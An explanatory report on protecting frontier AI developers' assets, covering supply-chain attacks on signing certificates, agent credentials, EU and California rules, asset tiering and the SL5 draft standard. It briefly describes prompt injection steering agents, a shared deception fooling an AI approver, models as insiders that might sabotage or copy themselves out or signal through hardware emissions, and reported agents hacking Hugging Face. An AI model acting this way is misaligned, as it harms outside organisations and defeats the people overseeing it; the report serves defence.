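OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes an attack that used Axios, an open-source library that programs use to send web requests. On March 31, 2026, an automated workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of the library. The workflow had access to one of the company's meta-assets, the certificate that identifies apps such as ChatGPT and Codex as OpenAI's. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from a news site also called Axios.

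OpenAI found two faults in the workflow's settings. The workflow referred to outside code by a label that can be moved to a new version, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period for newly released packages. Waiting even a few days gives others time to discover that a release is malicious.

OpenAI concluded from the order of the workflow's steps that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update their apps. Canceling the old certificate at once could have stopped people from installing genuine apps, so OpenAI instead blocked new notarizations, the Apple approvals that macOS normally requires before it opens a downloaded app. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate or accessed user data.

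A second attack came within weeks. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware in another open-source library infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI had started to introduce waiting periods after the Axios incident, but the two devices didn't have them yet. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so OpenAI replaced its certificates again, and Mac users had to update by June 12.

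If certificates are kept in a repository, an attacker can reach them through any laptop that can open it. Under the clean source principle, those laptops would need as much protection as the certificates. Moving the certificates' private keys to isolated hardware would be easier than protecting every laptop that well.

Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights, and the certificates don't give access to the weight store. But OpenAI's engineers use Codex, so if an attacker signed a fake version with one of the certificates and got an engineer to install it, the fake could run with that engineer's access.

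*Securing our future* (2026) reports that Microsoft's default settings stop 83 percent of its build pipelines from using unapproved package sources. But an approved source can still offer a malicious version of a popular library, so the developer also needs the waiting period.

### Credentials for AI agents

AI agents now write most of the code at leading developers, and they need credentials to read repositories, run tests and start jobs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had become routine, though the company would have rejected it a year earlier.

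If 500 engineers each run ten agents, and each agent can log in to three systems, the developer has 15,000 extra credentials to manage. As with staff access to weights, each credential should expire when the agent's task ends.

Agents also make it harder to trace who controls what. A web page or bug report can contain hidden instructions that an agent follows, so anyone who writes text the agent reads may gain some control over it. An agent that reads outside text therefore shouldn't have administrator rights. It also shouldn't be able to change the signing workflow without a person's approval, because a few altered lines could make the workflow send the certificate to someone else.

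OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read any key stored in the agent's environment. It recommends keeping keys for outside services with a credential broker, which could work like this:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret key.
2. The broker checks whether the rules allow the request.
3. If they do, the broker adds the key and forwards the request.
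4. The broker returns the result to the agent without the key.

Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic making the same argument, that credentials that never enter an agent's sandbox can't be stolen from it. A broker protects the key, but the agent can still do whatever the broker's rules allow, which may include deleting checkpoints. The broker is also a meta-asset, since it holds the keys for many agents.

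OpenAI (2026) describes how it limits Codex inside the company. A sandbox restricts which files Codex can change. Codex can connect to approved sites but needs permission for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set rules that users can't override, and logs record users' requests, approvals and the results of Codex's actions.

A second AI agent can approve some of the first agent's actions outside the sandbox. This spares engineers many interruptions, but it makes the second agent a meta-asset too. If both agents run on similar models, the same deceptive text might fool both, so the second agent's approval protects less than an independent person's. The developer can let the second agent approve routine actions and require a person to approve any change to a meta-asset.

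Governments are still deciding what to require. In May 2026, CISA and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance that warns of AI agents gaining excessive privileges and of gaps in accountability (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

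In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an AI agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. One workable approach is to give each agent its own identity, link that identity to the person who started the agent, and add permissions one task at a time.

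Booth and colleagues also ask how to rate information that an agent combines from several sources. An agent might read a chip order, a training schedule and a list of new datasets, none of them very secret, and work out the developer's plans for its next model. The agent's access would then need more protection than any one of the three documents.

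## EU and California rules, and a worked ranking of assets

The first rules on frontier AI security focus much more on model weights than on keys and login systems. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Both center on unreleased weights, but the Code lists specific protections, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own rules.

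### What the EU Code requires

A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter first sets a "Security Goal," which names the attackers its defenses should stop. These have to include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The developer then adopts the measures in an appendix, or explains to the EU's AI Office how other measures achieve the same result. For unreleased weights, the main ones are:

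- Keep a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold weights.
- Raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
- Encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and keep the encryption keys on a dedicated security chip.
- Check at least every six months which people and programs may access weights.
- Limit how much data can leave through software that has access to weights.
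- Run background checks on people who might read or change the weights, or manage the systems that control access to them.

The registry formally requires developers to state where an asset is. If the theft of weights amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The Code exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. Requiring heavy protection for such a model would make little sense, because a thief could easily get a better one for free. But the Code doesn't specify whether the model has to be worse at everything or only overall.

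### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the training threshold is based on computing power, a company that trains a very capable model efficiently could stay below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

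Each of these developers must publish a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. That covers tampering as well as theft, but the law sets no minimum level of security. The company may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets.

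The law defines "model weight" but not "unreleased." The second term presumably means that the company hasn't published the weights, since otherwise the duty would end once customers could use the model, even though the weights were still secret.

California requires a company to report the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury." If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, this rule wouldn't require the company to tell the state. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, about 0.1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

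### What both leave out

| Asset | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Detailed list of measures | The company describes its own measures |
| Algorithmic insights | No specific protection | No specific protection, though companies may redact trade secrets |
| Training data | Checks for tampering | Nothing specific |
| Keys and access systems | Storage of encryption keys, background checks on some staff | Nothing specific |
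| Customers' conversations | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Other laws protect customers' data and trade secrets, so an asset with a gap in the table may still have legal protection. But a company that built its inventory from these two texts would cover weights in detail and very little else.

The Code also creates a new place where insights can leak. Developers must tell the AI Office about new architectures that greatly improve efficiency, and outline how they plan to improve a model over the next six months. A developer's inventory should therefore list the AI Office as an outside container. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and SB 53 requires the office to limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

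### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is €600 million.

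The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission mainly wants to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. She didn't name the companies that received the requests.

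By October, the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A complete registry of weights wouldn't have prevented such an escape, because it records where a model is but not what the model can reach.

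In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

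Legislators introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, on December 7. It isn't law, but Mowshowitz (2026) supports it in *RTFB* and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that one choice California faces in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That choice will also matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have similar legal frameworks.

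### How companies' frameworks follow the rules

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a framework based on the Code could look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer. The developer must reach RAND's SL3 before developing a model that could, for example, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no more than the cost of human experts. METR warns that the measures may not be sufficient. The template also repeats the Code's exemption for models less capable than a downloadable one.

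The Code asks developers to explain how far their security matches outside guidance, and gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. Google DeepMind's framework already refers to RAND's security levels, while Anthropic's has moved away from fixed lists of controls.

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, an engineer who leaves a checkpoint on a laptop could put a company in breach if its framework bans storing weights on laptops, but not if it promises only "appropriate safeguards."

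### Scoring an invented developer's assets

Neither set of rules helps a company rank its other assets against its weights. Suppose a developer sells one flagship model and is post-training the next. Its security team scores each asset from 1 to 5 on five questions, using 2 and 4 for cases in between.

| Question | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm would theft do? | Almost none | Serious, but the company could recover within a year | Many deaths, or the loss of the company's lead |
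| How much harm would alteration or deletion do? | Almost none | Serious, but the company could recover within a year | Many deaths, or the loss of the company's lead |
| How easy is it to copy? | Takes months | Takes hours | Takes seconds |
| What would a replacement cost? | Under $10,000 | About $1 million | Over $100 million |
| How long does it stay valuable? | Under a month | Six to twelve months | Over ten years |

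The team gives keys and logins the same theft score as the most valuable asset they open. The table includes the total only to show what goes wrong if the team uses it.

| Asset | Theft | Alteration | Copying | Replacement | Duration | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model's weights | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Key that decrypts those weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
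| Identity administrator's login | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Flagship model's weights | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Unreleased model's training recipe | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Training codebase | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Training environments and graders | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| Cleaned web text | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 2 |
| Customers' conversations | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
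| Archive of past experiments | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| Unpublished evaluation questions | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| Ordinary bug reports | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The weights score only 2 for copying because the company limits outgoing data.

### Why the total misleads

The archive of past experiments ranks as high as the unreleased weights by total score. The identity administrator's login ranks eleventh out of twelve, although a thief could use it to get the weights.

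The login ranks low because it is easy to replace, which gives it four points fewer than the weights. But replacing the login doesn't recover a stolen model. Even if both harm scores are doubled, the login still ranks below the archive, with 21 points to the archive's 25.

The scores also don't measure amounts, so adding them treats unequal steps as equal. Going from 4 to 5 for theft may be the difference between a terrible year and thousands of deaths, while going from 4 to 5 for copying saves a thief a few minutes.

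The team therefore sets the tier by the higher of the two harm scores, much as FIPS 199 gives a system the highest rating of any information on it.

| Tier | Highest harm score | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Nobody reads, changes or deletes the asset without a second person's approval; access is temporary, and a registry lists every copy |
| 2 | 4 | Only named people have access, on company-managed devices; software logs every access, and changes need a review |
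| 3 | 3 | Only the project team has access, and managers check the list every year |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | Any employee can log in and read it |

The other three scores help the team decide how to protect an asset within its tier. For example, a limit on outgoing data helps protect weights but not a training recipe. An archive that would cost over $100 million to recreate needs good backups. The team uses the duration score to set the date of the next review.

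Cleaned web text is in Tier 2 only because someone could poison it. The company can let all its researchers read the text, as long as it controls who can change it.

A single score of 5 puts an asset in Tier 1, so managers may exaggerate the importance of their own projects. The team can ask for a short written scenario for every 5, naming who would take or alter the asset and what they could then do. If nobody can write a plausible one, the team should lower the score.

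### Four hard cases

A two-year-old model that the company no longer offers may belong in Tier 4, because better models are available for free and nobody would notice if someone altered this one. Before relaxing the rules, the team should check whether the weights might reveal an architecture that the company still uses, and whether the company trained the model on customers' conversations. The model may be able to reproduce some of those conversations, which would be just as harmful however outdated the model is.

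The refusal-free variant of the flagship is harder to rank. The team first gives it a 5 for theft because it helps with weapons questions that the flagship refuses. But a thief with the flagship's weights could remove the refusal training with a little fine-tuning, so the flagship shouldn't be a tier lower. If tests of the variant show that it could help someone kill many people, both belong in Tier 1.

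The two still need different rules for use. Customers can safely query the flagship, but anyone who can query the variant gets its dangerous answers without stealing anything. The company should restrict who can use the variant as well as who can read its weights.

Engineers may want a training log on a dashboard that everyone can see. Even if the log lists only the number of chips and the speed of training, a rival could use those figures to estimate the model's size. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If 20,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and the cluster processes 6.7 million tokens per second, the model uses about 200 billion weights per token. A full log may also record changes to the data mixture, which makes it a copy of the training recipe and puts it in Tier 2. The company can show progress as a percentage on the dashboard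 and keep the rest of the log with the recipe.

A vulnerability report's tier can change within days. Suppose a tester discovers that the weight store accepts forged logins and files the report alongside ordinary bug reports. Until engineers fix the flaw, anyone who reads the report could use it to reach the weights, so it belongs in Tier 1. The report also needs protection from alteration, because an intruder who marked the flaw as fixed could keep using it. The company should approve a repair team in advance so that the Tier 1 rules don't delay the fix. Once someone has tested the fix and checked other systems for the same flaw, the report can move to Tier 3 or 4.

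### When an asset should move down a tier

A closed model becomes less valuable to a thief as downloadable models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity in October.

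Suppose the company finishes a leading model three months before releasing it, and both gaps stay the same. The table shows how far ahead of open-weight models a thief would be.

| When the thief takes the weights | Lead overall | Lead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 6 months | 9 to 10 months |
| Release day | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3 to 4 months |
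| Seven months after release | None | None |

Three months after release, the stolen model would be unremarkable at most tasks but still better at hacking than anything a criminal could download. The company should therefore wait until downloadable models have caught up in every area, including hacking, before it lowers the theft score. The Code's exemption should work the same way, because a test based on overall ability could end a model's protection while the model is still unusually dangerous.

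The figures justify scheduling a review about seven months after release, but not moving the model automatically. Raschka used general benchmark scores, which can hide a large lead in one dangerous skill, and either gap could widen or narrow within months. At the review, the company should test its model against the best downloadable ones on each ability that worries it. If the results are unclear, it should keep the stricter rules.

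Alteration may still matter even when theft no longer matters much. If customers still use the flagship, an attacker could harm them by planting a backdoor in it, even if better models are free to download. Its alteration score of 4 keeps it in Tier 2 until the company retires it, though fewer restrictions on reading the weights may be enough. The Code doesn't make this distinction, since its exemption removes the measures against both theft and sabotage.

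Assets can also move up the ranking. If researchers find a post-training method that makes an old model much better at designing pathogens, the company has to raise the model's theft score and needs to know where all the copies are. It should therefore keep a model in the registry after moving it down, until someone has deleted the last copy.

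## The SL5 draft standard: from asset classes to network zones and clearances

After sorting its assets into tiers, a developer must decide which buildings and networks to keep them in and who may have access. The SL5 draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026, covers both questions for a company that expects the most capable attackers in the world. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 people contribute to the technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The acknowledgments list the heads of security at OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though this doesn't imply that they endorse everything in the draft.

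### The attacker and the assets

The draft is designed to defend against RAND's top category of attacker, a state with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. It is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. This explains much of the design, which protects a model used inside the company and does not provide for serving it to the public.

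The draft lists four kinds of critical assets. The table shows the threat to each and the rule that does most to protect it.

| Critical asset | Danger | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Theft of the weights | Isolated networks with a limit on outgoing data |
| AI research and software | A rival uses them to build a comparable model | A network with no outside connections, in shielded rooms |
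| Inputs, such as training data | Poisoning and backdoors | Screening in a separate staging area |
| Outputs | Distillation, reverse engineering | The same closed network, which keeps outputs inside the company |

A covered model is a frontier model that passes capability thresholds the company sets itself. A company could avoid the strictest rules by setting its thresholds too high. The company also has to predict whether a model will pass them, because the weights need protection from the first useful checkpoint. The safest course is to apply the full rules from the start of any training run that might produce a covered model.

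RAND's 2024 report dealt only with theft, whereas the draft aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The draft also treats a misaligned or hijacked AI model as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It has no measures specifically for that threat yet, but a closed network hinders a model in much the same way as it does a human spy.

### An overlay on NIST's catalog

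Like the overlays that NIST is preparing for AI systems, the draft adapts the controls in SP 800-53. Many of those controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One calls for entry vestibules at locations the organization chooses. The draft specifies "All Red Zone entry and exit points" and adds guidance on doors and sensors. Thiergart and colleagues chose the overlay format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53, and because an overlay contains only what SL5 adds to it.

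The draft contains 43 controls, far fewer than SL5 needs. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A later version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud companies that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the same rules and adds optional overlays for further needs.

### From the street to the weights

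The design has two kinds of area within a building, Black Zones and Red Zones. The SL5 Network runs only inside Red Zones, and the Weight Enclaves are isolated parts of that network.

| Place | What may be there | What code may run | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Anything with no network path to protected information | No special limit | No special limit |
| Red Zone | The SL5 Network's hardware and the desks where staff use it | Depends on the network | As little sound and radio emission as possible |
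| SL5 Network, outside the enclaves | Research, software, less capable models | Untested experiments in confined environments, otherwise mainly approved software | Encrypted traffic to other SL5 sites, but nothing over an outside network |
| Weight Enclave | Covered models and the systems that need their weights | Only tested, signed code | Data up to a fixed rate, and larger transfers on encrypted drives |

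**Black Zones**, such as ordinary offices with internet access, can be in the same building as Red Zones. The sales team could work down the hall from the researchers without any connection to the researchers' network.

**Red Zones** follow US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproof barrier, with windows only where a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. Shielding keeps radio emissions in, and separate power equipment makes it harder to learn what the computers are doing from their electricity use.

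Thiergart and colleagues apply more or fewer of the government's building rules depending on which assets a company wants to protect. A company concerned only about the theft of weights and keys can follow fewer rules than one that also wants to protect its research and prevent sabotage. Soundproofing, for example, helps protect research but not weights.

**The SL5 Network** has an air gap, meaning that no cable or wireless link connects it to an outside network. It can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco, as long as each site meets the same building rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. The second device adds another point of failure. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and a failure in either cuts the link, expected downtime rises from about nine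 to 17.5 hours a year. The draft standard leaves open how to provide backups.

**Weight Enclaves** hold the covered models. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and interpretability research on these models happen there because they need direct access to the weights. Engineers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, and they have to test and sign a program before it goes in. The racks need their own shielding, which reduces the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. One reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

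The divisions are easiest to follow in an experiment designed by a covered model:

1. The model, running in an enclave, writes a short plan for an experiment.
2. The plan crosses the enclave's boundary and counts toward the limit on outgoing data.
3. A less capable model in the wider SL5 Network turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine with few permissions.
4. The results go back into the enclave, and the covered model decides what to try next.

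This arrangement lets the company run thousands of untested programs without putting any of them next to its best model. It doesn't work for experiments on the covered model's weights, because that code has to run in the enclave.

### Five levels of clearance

A foreign intelligence service can bypass walls and encryption by recruiting an insider. The draft therefore gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access it gives to covered models and important security systems.

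| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Closer than at SenL-2 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Closer than at SenL-3 | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-party authorization |
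| SenL-5 | Interviews with the employee and references | Intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. SenL-5 is for the custodians of model weights, one of whom must take part in every two-party authorization involving the weights.

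Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. People with SenL-5 may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including people with SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Since every desk connected to the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, this rule affects far more people than the custodians.

A company might have 300 researchers who use the network every day and 30 custodians. If the researchers have lower clearances, each custodian has to escort ten of them all day. If the company gives all 300 researchers SenL-5, it has to repeat about 277 of the most thorough checks a year, and a clearance meant for custodians becomes an ordinary condition of employment, which is the over-classification problem applied to people. It would make more sense to require SenL-5 only for rooms with access to the enclaves and let researchers with SenL-4 work unescorted elsewhere.

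The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening*, part of a working copy updated in June 2026, points in that direction by referring to vetting people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. But the *Security Architecture Overview* from the same working copy still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone.

### A narrow pipe for a large file

The draft's last defense for the weights is hardware at the boundary of each enclave that limits how fast data can leave. Even an intruder who has taken over every computer inside can't exceed that limit. Software can enforce a limit too, but an intruder with administrator rights might be able to switch it off.

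The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the transfer rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, transferring it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The next table shows how this time changes with asset size and transfer rate.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 TB | 93 days | 2.5 years |
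| Model compressed to half its size | 500 GB | 46 days | 1.3 years |
| A tenth of the compressed model | 50 GB | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Training codebase | 2 MB | 16 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

The 50 GB row reflects RAND's warning that a thief might need only part of a model. For the theft of 50 GB to take two years, the company would have to lower the limit to about 6.3 kilobits per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second at 16 bits per token.

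As the last row shows, the limit barely protects code, so the company has to rely on its staff, the building and the air gap to keep its research secure.

Thiergart and colleagues want each company to set its own rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The company should also account for every enclave that holds the same model. If four enclaves can each send out 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all four can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in 23 days instead of 93.

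The limit suits a company's own research better than a public service. A service that sends out a million tokens per second at 16 bits each needs 16 megabits per second, and a thief with that much bandwidth could take 1 TB in less than six days. The paper acknowledges that the method works only when a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

A limit of 100 kilobits per second allows 6,250 tokens per second, which is enough for only 125 AI agents if each writes 50 tokens per second and sends them all out of the enclave. If nine tenths of the text is reasoning that nobody outside needs, the company can remove it first and run 1,250 agents. The draft recommends removing such text, combining results, and moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. Interpretability tools are an obvious candidate to move, since the 33 TB of recorded activations in the earlier example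 would take more than eight years to send out at 1 megabit per second.

A covered model can't serve the public from the SL5 Network, because the network isn't connected to the internet. To sell access, the company would have to put a copy somewhere else, and a state could attack that copy instead. The design therefore protects a model fully only until its release. That may be acceptable if the company's most valuable model is always unreleased, but managers would have to treat each release as a decision to lower the model's security.

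### Training across several sites

Each Weight Enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A company has to use an encrypted drive to move a model between them. That drive holds a complete copy of the weights and isn't subject to the limit on outgoing data, so it needs an entry in the inventory and two people to guard it.

The rule is a serious obstacle for a company that spreads one training run over several data centers. After each training step, the sites have to combine the weight adjustments they have calculated. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the adjustments take up 2 TB, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. If a normal run combines them every ten seconds, it does so 8,640 times a day, while a courier might be able to carry them between sites once a day.

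Thiergart and colleagues admit that distributed training may be infeasible under these conditions. They speculatively suggest that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange their adjustments to the model on drives once a day. Reinforcement learning suits this better than pretraining because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which each site can do separately. But the sites' versions of the model would grow increasingly different between deliveries, and nobody has shown that this would work at frontier scale.

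The alternative is to allow fast encrypted links between enclaves. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether such links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If cryptographers and network engineers can show that they do, the Task Force may change the rule. Otherwise, a company has to build a single site large enough for its whole training run, and it has to decide this years before the run starts.

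### Chips that can't yet do the job

The draft calls for accelerators that protect a model even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. Current confidential computing provides only part of this protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of it depends on a secure area of the server's CPU, whereas under the draft the accelerator would control access to its own memory. Chip makers also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, which a state could attempt.

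An intruder can also combine harmless operations into a harmful one. Suppose one approved operation moves a block of weights into temporary memory, and another sends the contents of temporary memory out as results. Both have valid signatures, but an intruder who runs them in the wrong order can get weights instead of results.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, lets the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. Merging doesn't need a chip maker's help, but it complicates the software, and researchers would presumably have to repeat the verification whenever they changed a merged operation.

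New chip security features take years because engineers have to design them before production starts. A developer that wants suitable chips by 2028 has to negotiate with suppliers well in advance and may have to buy hardware designed for a security level it hasn't yet decided to adopt. The authors don't know whether such chips will be available in time.

### Can a company vet its own spies?

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is limited. An employer can call references and search court records, but can't check whether an intelligence agency has seen an applicant meet a foreign handler. The state services that SL5 is meant to stop are also best able to prepare a recruit with a clean history.

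The SL5 Task Force's text on screening describes two options. Under a formal government partnership, officials would investigate employees and decide on their clearances. This would provide the strongest assurance but might require new laws. Alternatively, companies can adopt the SenL system on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information with them. The text describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, so jobs that require it don't yet have a settled procedure.

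Even the weaker option has legal problems, because privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the higher levels require. The draft standard also leaves open how to compare checks on foreign citizens with those on Americans. That could determine who is allowed to work on the best models at companies that recruit AI researchers worldwide.

The draft also lets a company's own head of security certify that its buildings meet the standard. That person may be under pressure to open a data center on time. The draft leaves open whether self-certification provides real assurance compared with government approval. Certification by an outside inspector with the power to refuse it would be more convincing, even without government involvement.

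### Doubts about feasibility and speed

Most published doubts concern SL5 as a goal, not this draft. Some of RAND's experts already doubted in 2024 that any system could achieve it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* itself says that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

Recent assessments suggest that developers are far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from December 4 that places both companies at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable ground for doubting the exact rating, but Anthropic had already acknowledged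 in an August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for its more capable models, and that no frontier developer's was.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort and warns that AI will also make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. If Nevo is right, a company that stays at SL3 will become less secure over time.

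The effect on research is harder to judge. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost the companies a lot, and the draft contains no estimate of the money or time involved. The ban on interactive coding, for example, could slow researchers down. An interpretability researcher might normally try 20 small changes to a program in a day, each based on the last result. If testing and signing took an hour per change, the researcher would probably manage eight at most. The company could approve a flexible analysis tool once and let researchers change only its settings, but the more flexible the tool, the harder it is to prove that nobody can use it to extract weights.

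The SL5 draft standard's main reply is that it aims to give companies an option, not make them work this way now. It aims to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. Until then, researchers could keep their present methods. The standard also designs the wider SL5 Network for fast experiments, so that the strictest rules would apply only near the weights.

That answers the objection about research speed only for the years before the switch. A company also can't build shielded data centers, obtain new chips and vet hundreds of people in six months, so it has to pay for most of the preparation in advance and may never use it. Preparing early still makes sense where the extra cost is small, for example by choosing a site with room for a Red Zone, because adding one later could mean rebuilding.

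*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest update to June 4 but still labels the standard version 0.1. The open questions are the same as in March. The task force also builds proofs of concept and advises AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of its co-leader. No developer appears to have published a trial of the full design.

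Anthropic's isolated research environments are the closest known equivalent, although the company hasn't presented them as a test of the draft. If it published the productivity losses it has been measuring there and described the work involved, other developers would have their first real evidence of how much an enclave slows people down.
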